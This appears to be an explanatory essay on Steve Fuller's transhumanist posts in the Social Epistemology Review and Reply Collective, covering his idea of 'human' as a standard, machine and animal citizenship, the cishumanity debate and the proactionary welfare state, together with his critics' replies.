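# Steve Fuller's Writing on Transhumanism in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective

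## Fuller, the reply site and the books behind his posts

Steve Fuller is a philosopher and sociologist at the University of Warwick in England, where he has been a professor since 1999 and holds the Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology. For more than a decade he has also written on transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to extend human powers beyond their present limits. He makes his case at length in his books, and has also published short pieces (essays, replies, answers to students, a recorded talk) in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, or SERRC, the online partner of a journal he founded in 1987.

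Social epistemology is the study of knowledge as a social product. Fuller adds a normative question about how people ought to organise its production. He posed the founding version in his 1988 book *Social Epistemology*, which SERRC's editor James Collier (2012) quotes at the head of his first annual report, *Year one of the SERRC*. Fuller asked how to organise the pursuit of knowledge when many people pursue it, each works on a limited part of it, all have "roughly the same imperfect cognitive capacities", and their access to one another's work varies. Answering this is closer to drafting a constitution than to the usual work of epistemologists, who ask when one person's belief counts as knowledge. In an interview for the site Serious Science, Fuller complained that philosophers treated knowledge as an individual matter and so missed the collective question of which truths will count in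 the world people want to build.

### How SERRC works

Collier, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, took over as executive editor of the journal *Social Epistemology* in 2009. He founded the collective the following year, and the site went live on 15 November 2011. The site's first editor, the sociologist Elisabeth Simbürger, wrote the launch announcement, *Social Epistemology Collective launched on-line* (2011), which Fuller forwarded to a scholarly mailing list. It described a group of 18 members who would review one another's contributions and favour short pieces, because a website can carry a response much faster than a journal can.

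Someone publishes an article in the journal or on the site, a critic replies on the site, the author answers, and anyone else may join in. Collier reports that every article in the journal's first two issues of 2012 drew at least one reply, and that every author responded at least once. His main example began with a journal article by Johannes Persson on explanation in the social sciences. The philosopher Daniel Little replied, Persson answered, and then Kimberly Chuang, a student in Little's course, wrote an article based on their exchange, to which both men responded.

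Fuller's transhumanist posts run from two to eleven pages, so in them he states positions that he defends at length in his books. A reader who sees only a post often gets the conclusion without the support, but a critic can press him on a single sentence and get an answer. The critics are often colleagues, though. *Who we are*, a SERRC membership page from 2014, lists 52 members in 19 countries, including Fuller, his co-author Veronika Lipinska and several people who debated or reviewed him: Adam Briggle, Robert Frodeman, David Budtz Pedersen and Francis Remedios.

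Fuller's longest exchange on the site is about post-truth. In 2017 Erik Baker and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes attacked his views on the subject, Fuller replied, they replied to him, and he replied again, all within three monthly issues. His pieces on transhumanism have seldom led to such long exchanges. The reader usually gets a claim and an objection, and has to work out the rejoinder alone. Frodeman published a critique called "Anti-Fuller" in 2015, and in 2022 Joshua Earle answered Fuller's essay on "cishumanity" (his word for the assumption that one must be born *Homo sapiens* to be human). SERRC's *Site Bibliography* lists no post by Fuller whose title suggests a reply to either man, but the list has gaps, so he may have replied.

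### Transhuman and posthuman, precaution and proaction

In spring 2014, Frodeman and Keith Wayne Brown taught an undergraduate metaphysics class at the University of North Texas, with Heidegger's *Introduction to Metaphysics* and Fuller's *Humanity 2.0* as the main readings. The class sent Fuller questions before a video call on 10 April, and *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* (Brown, Dwinnel and colleagues 2014) contains his written answers. Six students and both teachers asked about topics ranging from intelligence tests to brain implants, with no follow-up questions.

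One student, Carl Jacob, asked how likely humanity was to reach a "posthuman" stage. Fuller assumed he meant "transhuman". People could become posthuman, he wrote, just by merging back into nature and letting their distinctly human features dwindle, which he called "a certain sort of radical Green paradise". Transhumanists, in his sense, keep the old ambition to rise above nature and look to science and technology for the means. For Fuller, then, the two words name opposite directions, whereas many transhumanists treat them as successive stages and call the fully enhanced being "posthuman". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose argument Jacob was citing, uses the word that way, and SERRC carried his "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" in 2017. Fuller says the distinction became canonical after Bostrom wrote. That is too strong, but his usage is at least consistent, and it explains why he can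 treat environmentalists as the real opposition.

The other pair of terms concerns risk. The precautionary principle is the rule that an innovation that may do serious harm should wait until someone has shown it to be safe enough. Fuller (2014), in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, calls it the Hippocratic oath's command to do no harm writ large, and complains that European Union law treats it as the default. The proactionary principle reverses the default, leaving people free to take risks for progress unless there is good reason to stop them. Fuller credits it to the philosopher Max More, who proposed it in 2004 against a report in which George W. Bush's bioethics council urged scientists to lower their ambitions for enhancing human beings. More held that calculated risk-taking is what raised *Homo sapiens* above other creatures. Fuller compares such risk-taking to the play of a seasoned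 gambler who keeps raising the stakes, loses only what he can afford, and studies each loss for clues about the next bet.

J. Britt Holbrook and Briggle had argued in a paper on SERRC, "Knowing and Acting", that the two rules blend into each other in practice. *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues, 2013) reproduces the e-mails that followed almost unedited, and they show the reply format at its best. Lipinska, the first to object, wrote that both camps want somebody to assess risks before acting, but that a principle also includes a judgement about which risks are acceptable. Holbrook answered that principles should guide an inquiry and never settle a decision by themselves.

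Fuller then wrote that the real difference lies in what a human being is for. A precautionary thinker sees people as part of a larger whole called nature, which gives their lives meaning. A proactionary thinker holds that nature has no meaning until humans give it one by using it for their own ends. Holbrook replied that Fuller had moved the discussion from policy to politics, and that building such a principle into policy meant sneaking in a particular philosophy with its picture of the human future already fixed.

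Later that day Fuller gave a more usable answer. He said that judges limit one principle by another, and that what matters is which they put first. His example was fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock. One can presume it is bad until its backers demonstrate minimal damage, or presume it is good until its opponents demonstrate probable damage. He conceded that in a sense the dispute comes down to the burden of proof, so long as that burden includes a view about where society is going.

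The concession matters because someone can accept one version of the contrast without the other. A regulator might put the burden of proof on fracking's opponents simply because gas is cheap, without supposing that nature exists to serve human ends, and someone with the most exalted view of human beings might demand strict proof of safety because of that view. Holbrook's account of European practice also fits the modest version better. As he reads the European Commission's position, the Commission may invoke the principle when an action could cause harm and scientists cannot determine how much, and the burden then passes to whoever wants to act. This is much narrower than a command to do no harm.

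### The books and the posts

Four books form the background to Fuller's SERRC pieces. *Humanity 2.0* (2011) is about what "human" has meant and could mean once biology and technology have made its meaning less certain. Times Higher Education's review (2012) describes the book as weighing two ways of rising above biology, through humanism and equality or through the aspiration to become like gods, before discussing technologies that promise enhanced humans. *Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0* (2012) is a shorter sequel about what this new human condition would demand of politics, education and religion.

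*The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), written with Lipinska, turns More's principle into a political programme for transhumanists, including a welfare state that supports people in taking risks. *Nietzschean Meditations* (2019) uses Nietzsche's idea of self-overcoming as a model for transhumanists and discusses how they should face death.

SERRC's involvement began in 2012, when Sabrina Weiss reviewed the first book, *Humanity 2.0*, there. David Winyard also reviewed it for the site early in 2013. *What's the Difference between the Second Coming and Humanity 2.0?* (Fuller 2013) is a reply to Winyard and the first of the posts below.

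| Date | Piece | Issue | Form | Interlocutor or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2013 | What's the Difference between the Second Coming and Humanity 2.0? | 2 (3) | Reply | David Winyard |
| Spring 2013 | Exchange on "Knowing and Acting" | 2 (5) | E-mail debate | Holbrook, Briggle, Lipinska |
| 2014 | "Personhood Beyond the Human" | 3 (2) | Conference reflections | The conference of that name |
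| Apr 2014 | Towards a Proactionary Welfare State | 3 (5) | Essay | David Budtz Pedersen |
| May 2014 | A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0 | 3 (6) | Written answers | North Texas class |
| 2014 | Why Superintelligence May Not Help Us Think about Existential Risks | 3 (10) | Critical comment | Nick Bostrom |
| 2014 | Transhumanism | 3 (11) | Joint piece with Lipinska | None |
| 2018 | Staying Human in the 21st Century Is Harder Than You Might Think | 7 (12) | Essay | None |
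| 2019 | From Transcendental Dopes to Transhumanists | 8 (9) | Essay | None |
| Sept 2019 | The Fork in the Road for the Future of Humanity | Video, 16 minutes | Talk | Royal Society, London |
| 2022 | The Problem of Cishumanity | 11 (2) | Essay | Joshua Earle replied |
| 2022 | Transhumanism in the Schools Redux | 11 (2) | Essay | None |
| 2022 | Digital Clones as the Epitome of Life as a Work of Art | 11 (3) | Exhibition text | Japanese museum show on robots |

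The site bibliography omits the reply to Winyard, though the post exists. Fuller originally wrote several of the pieces for other places. He wrote the welfare-state essay for a handbook from Policy Network, a British centre-left think-tank, and the text on digital clones to hang beside one at the National Museum of Emerging Science and Innovation. He also sends SERRC a message at the end of most years, and two of these are closely related to transhumanism. The 2021 message, SERRC's closing essay for that year, was about Facebook's "metaverse", and the next year's was about apocalypse.

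No SERRC post by Fuller on transhumanism was found from 2024 to 2026. The last entry under his name in the bibliography is a piece on Kant from December 2023. This is weak evidence that he has stopped, since the bibliography's entries end in spring 2024. The site was still publishing in February 2026, when *Structure, Culture, and Norms* (2026), a contribution to a dialogue about feminism and logic, appeared there.

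### Is the transhumanist the same Fuller?

In 2018 Remedios and the philosopher Val Dusek published *Knowing Humanity in the Social World*, a study of Fuller's work from roughly 2003 to 2017. Remedios had covered the earlier period in a book of his own. Fuller wrote the foreword to the 2018 book, and SERRC then published three reviews of it, the last and longest by Collier. The reviewers had to decide whether Fuller's 1988 work on organising inquiry and his later writing about leaving *Homo sapiens* behind belonged to one project.

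SERRC published the review by Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science at the University of South Florida, under the title "Fuller's roter Faden". "Roter Faden" is German for "red thread", an idiom for the theme that connects a body of work, so Turner frames Fuller's work as continuous.

Alcibiades Malapi-Nelson, of Humber College in Canada, argues in *On a Study of Steve Fuller* (2018) that Fuller's more controversial positions have one main source, his worry about what will become of humanity as new technologies disrupt it. Malapi-Nelson starts with Fuller's old quarrel with Bruno Latour, the French sociologist who treated agency as distributed across networks of people and things. Fuller thinks that if objects act as people do, nobody in particular is responsible, and human dignity erodes. Malapi-Nelson sees the same concern for dignity in Fuller's later attacks on Darwinism. In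 Fuller's transhumanism, that dignity no longer depends on the human species at all, and Malapi-Nelson singles out Remedios and Dusek's sentence that for Fuller "humanity would continue if homo sapiens end".

He also describes a shift in the theory of knowledge, in which Fuller moved from asking what a true picture of the object would be to asking what becomes possible once one alters the knower. This is the most convincing link anyone in the discussion offers. The 1988 question was how to organise people given their "imperfect cognitive capacities", which were treated as fixed, while transhumanism makes those capacities one more thing to redesign.

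Malapi-Nelson clearly admires Fuller. When he wrote of Fuller's gradual "coming out" as a Catholic, a reader asked for evidence in the comments, and Malapi-Nelson narrowed the claim to a growing openness about a Jesuit education. Collier (2018), in *Social Epistemology for the One and the Many*, was harder on Remedios and Dusek's book. Collier charged them with accepting a strict technological determinism, the belief that technology determines how society develops, and headed one part of the essay "Impoverishing Critical Engagement".

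Fuller's own account only partly supports continuity. In a 2016 response to his critic William Lynch, he wrote that social epistemology had leaned this way from the start, because he had always wanted a philosophy that sets out what science ought to do. But he said he had begun to combine faith in scientific progress with the belief that God made humans in his own image roughly a decade earlier. Lynch regards the result as a retreat, and his *After the Gold Rush* (2018) contrasts it with the naturalistic social epistemology Fuller began with. The 1988 question allows for redesigning the knower but requires neither that nor God, so a reader can accept Fuller's account of how to organise inquiry and still reject the transhumanism.

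## What makes a being human: likeness to God or membership of a species

Fuller holds that "human" names a standard, and that *Homo sapiens* is only the first species to have members who meet it. He has argued for this piecemeal, in SERRC posts and in essays elsewhere that restate or extend them. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Words such as "good" and "knowing" mean the same whether people apply them to God or to themselves. God has these qualities without limit, and people have less of them.
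2. What makes people human is their share in these qualities, and they can increase it, above all through science and technology.
3. So "human" is a standard, and it always lies somewhat above whoever meets it best at the moment.
4. Birth as *Homo sapiens* does not suffice to meet the standard. For most of recorded history, most of the species did not count as human.
5. Birth as *Homo sapiens* is not necessary either, since the standard concerns what a being can do and leaves its ancestry and material open.
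6. So an animal or a machine that meets the standard is human.

### Duns Scotus against Heidegger

Fuller wrote about religion from his first SERRC post on transhumanism, which replied to a review by Winyard. Winyard later co-edited an issue of *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* on the subject (2020). In the title of his reply, Fuller asked how the Second Coming, Christ's return at the end of history, differs from Humanity 2.0. Both offer people a transformed life, but Christians expect God to bring about the Second Coming, while people would have to bring about Humanity 2.0 themselves.

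The theology is clearer in the answers that Fuller wrote for the North Texas class a year later, which Brown and colleagues published. A student asked whether Heidegger's essay on technology had influenced him. Fuller said that it had not, at least on the surface, but that he and Heidegger both drew on John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan theologian of around 1300 on whom Heidegger wrote an early thesis. Fuller takes the doctrine of univocal predication, step 1 above, from Scotus. Under this doctrine, if God is all-knowing, then "knowing" means the same for God as it does for us, "except we've got less of it". Remedios, writing for LSE (2013), explains that on Fuller's reading, Scotus held that people differ from God in degree, while Thomas Aquinas held the rival view that they differ in kind. If Aquinas is right, a person who learns more comes no closer to knowing as God knows. Fuller needs Scotus's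 view because people might be able to reduce a difference in degree.

Fuller (2019), in *The metaphysical standing of the human*, supports this with a passage in which Scotus distinguishes two kinds of infinity. A quantity is potentially infinite if one can always add another part to it, just as one can always count one number higher. Scotus then asks his reader to imagine that all the parts one could add exist at once. That would be an actual infinity, a whole with nothing outside it. Fuller matches potential infinity to the human point of view, which takes in the world piece by piece, and actual infinity to God's. He reads Scotus as suggesting that one can be converted into the other.

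I doubt the passage takes Fuller that far. Scotus describes what an actual infinity would be like "if this could be done", and nobody reaches one by adding parts. A person who doubles their knowledge still knows a finite amount, infinitely less than an infinite mind. "Knowing" could therefore mean the same for God and for people even if people never close the gap. Scotus does give Fuller a direction, since on this account people who learn more gain more of something God has. That may be enough for a standard that always exceeds whoever meets it.

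Frodeman and Brown also sent Fuller two passages from Heidegger's *Introduction to Metaphysics*. In one, Heidegger defines human beings as "sayers", whose speech separates them from stones, plants, animals and gods. In the other, he argues that there was never a time without human beings, because time exists only as human time. Fuller thinks both passages define people by what they lack, since people are stuck in time and cannot keep silent, while Heidegger's God is outside time and beyond language. Fuller calls this a "negative anthropology", after negative theology, the practice of describing God only by what God is not. He adds that God need not exist for Heidegger's purpose, since only the difference between God and people matters.

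Fuller disagrees that people are permanently cut off from God. He believes that communication with God is still possible, and that people have begun to restore it through science and technology and to recover an "elusive sense of divinity". He interprets the whole transhumanist movement this way, including the hope of a singularity.

In the 2019 article, Fuller gives a clearer reason why science should do this, and his main evidence is mathematics. Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, worried that a finite animal directly experiences only a small part of the reality that mathematicians describe, and wanted to bring science back within human limits. His student Alexandre Koyré, a historian of science, saw the same mathematics as a way out of those limits. Fuller sides with Koyré, arguing that non-Euclidean geometry began as a conceptual fancy and then proved instrumental in early twentieth-century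 physics, which would be odd if people were no more than finite animals. He opposes Kant, who confined knowledge to what beings like us can experience. "From Transcendental Dopes to Transhumanists", the title of Fuller's SERRC essay from the same year, probably refers to the same contrast, since "transcendental" is Kant's word for his own approach.

### Citizenship for animals and machines

In the class, Jacob asked whether the line between pre-human and posthuman would eventually collapse. Fuller said no, because "human" will remain a standard, though *Homo sapiens* will not be the only beings to meet it. He expected animals and machines to count as human too, and did not think this should surprise anyone, given how long people took to agree that all *Homo sapiens* are human.

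Fuller had been working on this for a conference at Yale in December 2013, and his SERRC essay "Personhood Beyond the Human" reflects on that event. The abstract of his talk, in the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Personhood Beyond the Human* (2014), distinguishes two ways of extending rights beyond humans. We can extend them to beings that share our evolutionary past, which favours animals, or to beings that share our hopes of progress, which favours machines. Fuller also suggested that people may now find either extension so easy because being human has come to matter less to them.

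Fuller makes the legal side of the argument in *Political and Legal Prolegomena to an Extended Republic of Humanity, or Transhumanity*. He argues that most of what people call the history of human rights is a history of civil rights, which a person had to earn by showing competence, usually in managing property. Birth into the species became enough to hold rights only with the United Nations declaration of 1948. Fuller prefers the older, republican model, in which citizens admit those they are willing to treat as equals. He proposes a "human citizenship" with something like an open immigration policy. Beings of any origin could apply, but each would have to meet the criteria that the society's members set.

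Fuller models the entrance examination on the Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden respondent and a machine passes if the judge takes it for a person. Because the judge never sees the respondent, it does not matter whether the respondent is made of carbon or silicon. In the original test the judge tries to pick out the computer to exclude it, whereas in what Fuller calls "Turing Test 2.0" the judge would admit any being that passes.

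This form of inclusion is demanding, and an ape would presumably have to change a good deal before Fuller called it human. Animal rights activists point out that apes and dolphins can set long-term goals and stick to them. Fuller replies that in that case the activists should want research into communicating with these animals, and into "uplift", the science-fiction writer David Brin's term for raising other species to human capacities. Instead they ask for sanctuaries and protection from bodily harm, a policy he compares to "separate but equal". He also doubts that they are sincere in speaking of rights when the animals would owe nothing in return.

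Fuller finds an opposite religious view behind the 1948 declaration. In the abstract of his Yale talk, he associates the document with the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain and with a natural-law tradition, going back to Aquinas, in which humans are a distinct kind of being.

The argument depends heavily on its historical premise, step 4, which has a flaw. In *Human Being=Homo Sapiens*, a short version of the argument for the website Edge, Fuller (2014) cites race, class and gender, sociology's "trinity of shame", as the marks of how far most people have been from full humanity. The usual explanation for the shame is that the people whom others enslaved or excluded were human all along, which means that birth into the species was sufficient and societies failed to see it. Fuller's 2019 article offers a partial reply through Mary Wollstonecraft's case for women's equality. She argued that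 women already met the standard men met, and that admitting them would raise it. So exclusion can be wrong because the excluded people would have met the standard. This reasoning supports including women and enslaved people, but not anyone who would fall short of the standard.

### Cishuman and cisgender

Fuller calls the view he rejects "cishuman", a word he credits to the philosopher Georg Theiner of Villanova University. Theiner came up with it in private conversation, on the model of "cisgender", which describes people whose gender identity matches their sex at birth.

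"The Problem of Cishumanity", which SERRC published in February 2022, opens with the word "cisgender". Fuller calls it a clever phrase that transgender activists introduced, and says they use it pejoratively to suggest that grounding gender in birth sex is one more social prejudice. He draws the parallel with species in *Who are 'You' in the Future of Humanity?*, an essay he wrote a month earlier for a research centre in Aachen. "Humanity", he argues, has from its earliest use implied that one can be educated into it, which is why universities have "humanities". Linnaeus narrowed the idea when he coined *Homo sapiens* in the eighteenth century, and people came to think of humanity as something they had at birth. Insisting on birth in the right species ranks origin above achievement, and Fuller places this in the long history of social discrimination.

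Joshua Earle replied to Fuller on SERRC with "Deadnames and Missing Chiralities" (a deadname is the name a transgender person has given up, and chirality is handedness). He begins with a different history of the word, tracing it to the German sexologist Volkmar Sigusch, who coined "cis-sexual" in the mid-1990s and explained his reasons in a 2015 interview. Fuller's subtitle is "Towards a Genealogy of 'Trans'", so an error about the vocabulary's origin is awkward for him. The origin also matters to the tone Fuller hears in the word, because a sexologist's technical term did not begin as an insult, even if some people have since used it as one. Fuller had been more careful in 2019, when he wrote that transgender people use it "sometimes pejoratively". Still, a reader can accept Earle's history and also think that reserving humanity for one species is a prejudice.

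The analogy has a bigger problem, which is that its two halves share only the claim that birth does not settle the matter. A transgender woman who says that she is a woman is usually making a claim about who she already is, on which she has special authority. Many transgender people object to having to prove such a claim to a panel, which is what Fuller requires of a candidate for humanity. In the Aachen essay, the "you" of the title is whoever decides who else belongs. Fuller would not accept a robot as human if it sincerely declared itself human but failed the test. Immigration, his own earlier comparison, fits much better, because a state may ask an applicant for citizenship to pass a test, and nobody thinks the applicant was already a citizen.

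Cushing, in *Against "Humanism"*, recalls an older comparison of the same sort, Peter Singer's claim that "speciesism", or bias in favour of one's own species, is wrong in the way racism and sexism are. Bonnie Steinbock objected that people treat animals differently because animals really are different from human beings, not merely because they have fur and feathers. Fuller can agree with Steinbock that real differences matter, which separates him from Singer. Singer bases a being's moral standing on its capacity to suffer, which a newborn child has, while Fuller looks for autonomy and the ability to carry duties, which a newborn lacks.

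### Who falls short

If birth is not sufficient for being human, some people will not qualify. Fuller's own examples of this are historical injustices, and he sets aside the most difficult cases, the very young and the severely disabled, in a subordinate clause. The worry that such people could lose their standing is familiar from American litigation over chimpanzees. An article from the Federalist Society warns that if courts grant animals personhood for their cognitive abilities, they may over time come to see the least intelligent humans more as they now see animals. It reports that the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe had a similar concern about the approach of Steven Wise, who brought such cases. In those cases the feared harm is a gradual side effect, whereas Fuller makes ability the criterion from the start.

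Fuller's idea of uplift provides part of an answer. He says that compulsory schooling and childhood vaccination were uplift for *Homo sapiens*, and that society has an obligation to everyone it regards as "capable of being rendered 'human'". Nearly every child fits that description. An adult with profound and permanent cognitive disability may not, in which case the obligation, as he words it, would not apply.

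Fuller's 2019 article contains a better answer, although he does not use it for this purpose. He describes two theories of rights. On a will-based theory, rights belong to those who can exercise them, and on an interest-based theory, they protect beings that have something to lose. He suggests that the task of "the human" is to reconcile the two. Doing so would make it possible to keep the test for citizenship and still guarantee protection to people who will never take it. But it would also bring back, at least for protection, something close to the rights of dependants that he scorned when activists claimed them for animals.

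Steps 3 and 6 are also in tension. Fuller told the class that the standard always exceeds whoever currently qualifies. Such a standard is an ideal that people can approach but never fully reach, so a professor and an infant both fall short. A test for citizenship, however, needs a pass mark that some people fully meet. Scotus's scale of degrees supports the ideal but does not determine where to draw the line, and Fuller leaves that decision to those who already qualify.

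Fuller knows that insiders are unreliable judges of who belongs. In the *Prolegomena* he compares Ovid's Narcissus, who flees from the nymph Echo when she repeats his own words, with the people who were suspicious of W. E. B. Du Bois as a black man with a Harvard doctorate. Members of a dominant group may recoil precisely when an outsider meets their standard, and Fuller says a true narcissist would never agree that anyone else had passed the Turing test. This is a good reason to hide the candidate from the judge, and I think it is an equally good reason not to let the judges choose the criteria.

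### Lynch and the loss of naturalism

Lynch objects to Fuller's theology. *Social Epistemology Transformed* (Lynch 2016) divides Fuller's work into three stages. Fuller first insisted that someone must decide how to organise inquiry, and then argued that the public should have more say in it. The third stage followed his testimony in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, an American court case over teaching intelligent design, the view that life shows the work of a designer. Since then, Fuller has held that people share a divine spark and may remake nature, including their own.

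Lynch points out that Fuller's second book had endorsed evolutionary biology as the basis for a science of science. Fuller changed his mind because he thinks naturalism, the view that nature is all there is, cannot explain how science arose. Scientists state laws for the centre of a black hole, where no animal could have any experience, and he thinks they could do so only by assuming that someone had made the world intelligible to them. Lynch answers that scientific insight may be a by-product of abilities that natural selection favoured for other reasons. This seems to me the better explanation, or at least the one that assumes less, and it also weakens the argument from mathematics. If abstract thought is a by-product, its success in physics is remarkable but no sign of kinship with God.

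Most of *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference* (Fuller, 2016) responds to Lynch's charge that a thinker who expects total knowledge to redeem every past sacrifice can excuse any amount of suffering. Theodicy is the attempt to justify God's ways in a world full of evil. Fuller grants that the God it defends may be rational and efficient without being very compassionate, and he thinks Darwin rejected this God largely on moral grounds. But he denies that compassion is a virtue in itself. He writes that it can do harm by making people feel safe when they are in real danger, and that the world's remaining misery is there to spur them to improve it. This reasoning leads him to the idea that people become more God-like by taking over the work of natural selection, which he identifies as the position of today's transhumanists.

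A moral defence of theodicy cannot settle whether evolution explains science, so Lynch still has the stronger case on that point. But his objection applies to only half of the argument, because steps 4 to 6 do not require God. A strict naturalist can hold that "human" is a status, that societies have granted it unevenly, and that a machine might earn it. The naturalist lacks, however, Fuller's reason for thinking that the standard points toward something higher and that people have a duty to follow it. In "Zombie Epistemology", a two-part critique for SERRC, Lynch allows that Fuller's transhumanism is interesting because it forces readers to think about where the species is going in the long run.

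### A cishuman transhumanist?

Fuller went on to use the word against a fellow transhumanist, Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher at John Cabot University in Rome. In *We Have Always Been Cyborgs* (2022), Sorgner argued for enhancement by mainly biomedical means and gave little credence to uploading minds into computers. Fuller's *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist* calls this a "profoundly cishuman approach", because it would allow only certain upright apes to become transhuman. The approach would have suited Julian Huxley, the biologist who coined "transhumanism" in the 1950s. But Fuller says those who revived the movement in the 1990s were thinking of a move from carbon to silicon, and More wrote his doctoral dissertation on whether a person's identity could survive such a move as information. Fuller also warns against judging what is possible by the current scientific consensus,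 since that has changed before. The physiologist Claude Bernard was already proposing the conquest of death as medicine's goal in the nineteenth century.

Sorgner, in *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*, replies that he never ruled out silicon-based persons and only finds them unlikely in the near future. He asks what a philosopher should build on if not current science. He also objects to the word "cishuman". A cisgender person identifies with the gender they were assigned at birth, so a cishuman should be someone who identifies with the species they were assigned at birth, and a transhuman someone who does not. By that logic, "cishuman" describes a person's sense of self and cannot name a theory about who may count as human.

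Sorgner is right about the analogy, and right that someone can doubt that machines will soon be persons and still be willing to recognise one that turned up. Fuller had also complained that Sorgner's cyborgs must begin life as *Homo sapiens* and may not leave the species afterwards. Sorgner denies the second part, since he had left open whether a posthuman would belong to a new species, and Fuller himself allows at one point in his review that Sorgner's transhumans might become a successor species. The first part is the one that matches Fuller's definition of "cishuman", and Sorgner's openness to silicon-based persons partly answers it. Their real disagreement may be about which word to broaden. Sorgner would broaden "person", perhaps far enough to include smartphones and avatars, and he thinks the traditional idea of human dignity is no longer plausible. Fuller wants to keep "human" as a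 title of honour and let more kinds of being earn it.

The artist Neil Harbisson, whom Fuller cites against Sorgner, does not fit either scheme well. Harbisson has an antenna in his skull that turns light into sound, and he campaigns for "cyborg rights" as distinct from human rights. His case is the closest in the dispute to a transgender person's, since he was born into one category and identifies with another. But Fuller's test is for those who want to be counted as human, and Harbisson is moving away from that category.

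## Enhancement, risk and the duties of the state

Fuller thinks many more people should be free to take risks like the surgery Harbisson had on his skull, and that the state should help them. He set out the political case in 2014 in "Towards a Proactionary Welfare State", which opens with an attack on the American political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what kind of society people would choose if they did not know which place in it they would occupy, and argued that they would make the worst place as good as they could. Fuller objects that this lets fear govern how people think about uncertainty. As a result, he argues, supporters and opponents of the welfare state agree that it exists to protect people from threats, and neither side expects it to help people seize opportunities.

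### A state for risk-takers

In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) use two rules from decision theory to explain Fuller's contrast between precautionary and proactionary policymakers. Precautionary policymakers follow maximin, which judges policies by their worst outcome, and proactionary policymakers follow maximax, which judges them by their best. Suppose a cautious policy leaves the poorer half of a society with an income of 40 each and the richer half with 60, while a riskier policy leaves them with 10 and 100 respectively. Maximin favours the cautious policy and maximax the risky one. But if each person in the richer half gives 30 to someone in the poorer half under the risky policy, the incomes become 40 and 70. Nobody is then worse off than under the cautious policy, so even a follower of Rawls could accept the risky one, provided the transfers are made.

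Fuller's best argument for involving the state concerns who can afford to take risks. At present, he writes, only self-described entrepreneurs are allowed to be openly proactionary, and only to make money. People credit them with a special gift for it, though Fuller wonders whether the gift is "prior wealth". Freedom to take risks is worth little to someone whom a single loss would ruin, so a state that wants everyone to have the entrepreneur's attitude has to do more than repeal prohibitions. Not all sociologists were persuaded that entrepreneurs are the right model. Responding to the book version of the argument in *Book review symposium*, David and Meredith (2016) object that faith in entrepreneurs does not disprove the value of expertise outside the market.

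Fuller draws three lessons from history for such a state. The first is that successful innovations benefit others more than the innovator, so later generations owe their ancestors a debt and should take comparable risks themselves. The second is that people's values adapt to what innovators do. Opponents of the motor car were right that it would pollute the air and cut people off from nature, but a generation grew up preferring speed and convenience. Catalytic converters and tighter pollution laws then dealt with the worst of the damage. The third is that a life has value beyond the living of it, so people should regard even their own lives as negotiable, and the state should remove the taboo that places a life's value mainly in "the body of one's birth".

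The car example helps Fuller less than he supposes. People who grow up with a technology usually come to like it, and presumably would have liked a different one too, so their approval is poor evidence that their grandparents chose well. The pollution laws also came from people who refused to adapt.

Freedom to take risks with one's own body requires only that the state not interfere, whereas a right to enhancement would require it to provide the treatment. Such a right is raised at the end of *Transhumanism* (2014), an encyclopedia entry from Warwick with the same title as the piece Fuller and Lipinska published on SERRC that year. Fuller very probably contributed to the entry, since it opens with a definition of transhumanism that he used again in *Nietzschean Meditations*. The entry suggests that the movement might become a theological heresy, a totalitarian vanguard or a libertarian elite,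 and that "perhaps" a renovated welfare state could uphold enhancement as a fundamental human right.

The history in the entry gives some reason for that "perhaps". Two twentieth-century forerunners of transhumanism, Russian Cosmism and Italian Futurism, attracted people who found liberal democracy indecisive, and Mussolini favoured the leading Futurist, Filippo Marinetti. A democratic welfare state would depart from these precedents and from the views of most living transhumanists, who, according to the entry, see themselves as libertarians.

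### Who pays when a risk goes wrong

Fuller accepts that experiments will hurt people. In *A Response to Michael Crow* (2015), he describes a society that lifts taboos and criminal sanctions from radical new ideas, and says the resulting harms "require recognition and compensation". In the welfare-state essay, he asks for better ways of monitoring and publicising what happens, and for adequate compensation, "if not restitution", for people the risk-takers violate. Yet he ends the essay by saying that proactionaries want a world where people "are not protected from the worst consequences of their actions" and are recognised for having done what they could with what they had.

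The two statements are compatible if they concern different people. For example, a woman might volunteer for an untested gene therapy that damages her liver and, unexpectedly, the health of a child she conceives later. On this reading, the state would owe the child compensation because the child never agreed to the risk. It would owe the mother recognition, perhaps in a form that keeps "her spirit alive", to adapt Fuller's phrase, but would not have to rescue her. Fuller does not make this distinction himself, and in his three-page essay he names no fund, tax or court to provide the compensation.

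Holbrook and Briggle had understood Fuller differently a year earlier. In their account, his proactionary state rewards citizens for taking risks and also protects them from the bad results. That state would be more generous and more workable than the one in the 2014 essay. Fuller's gambler loses only what he can bear to lose, and most people need a safety net to bear a loss. If the state withdraws it, the rich will go on experimenting and the poor will sensibly avoid the risk, which is roughly the situation Fuller set out to change.

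Holbrook and Briggle also offer a better way of dividing the costs. They think policymakers should talk less about the burden of proof and more about a "burden of risk", which would mean settling three matters in each case:

- who has to find out how likely the harm is;
- who bears the risk of which harm;
- who will repair the damage, and how.

For the gene therapy, a public authority might require the company to pay for trials and insure any children, while letting informed adults accept the danger to themselves. Fuller's volunteer would then be free to take part and would know the terms in advance.

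They argue for this because they think the precautionary and proactionary principles differ only in degree. Nobody wants to release a wholly unknown chemical or halt all industry, so the dispute is about how much to know before acting. The same person or group may also favor different principles on different issues. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking and proactionary about solar power. Holbrook and Briggle also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who pointed out that strict drug testing protects patients from bad medicines but delays their access to good ones. A dying patient who asks for an untested drug can therefore appeal to either principle equally well.

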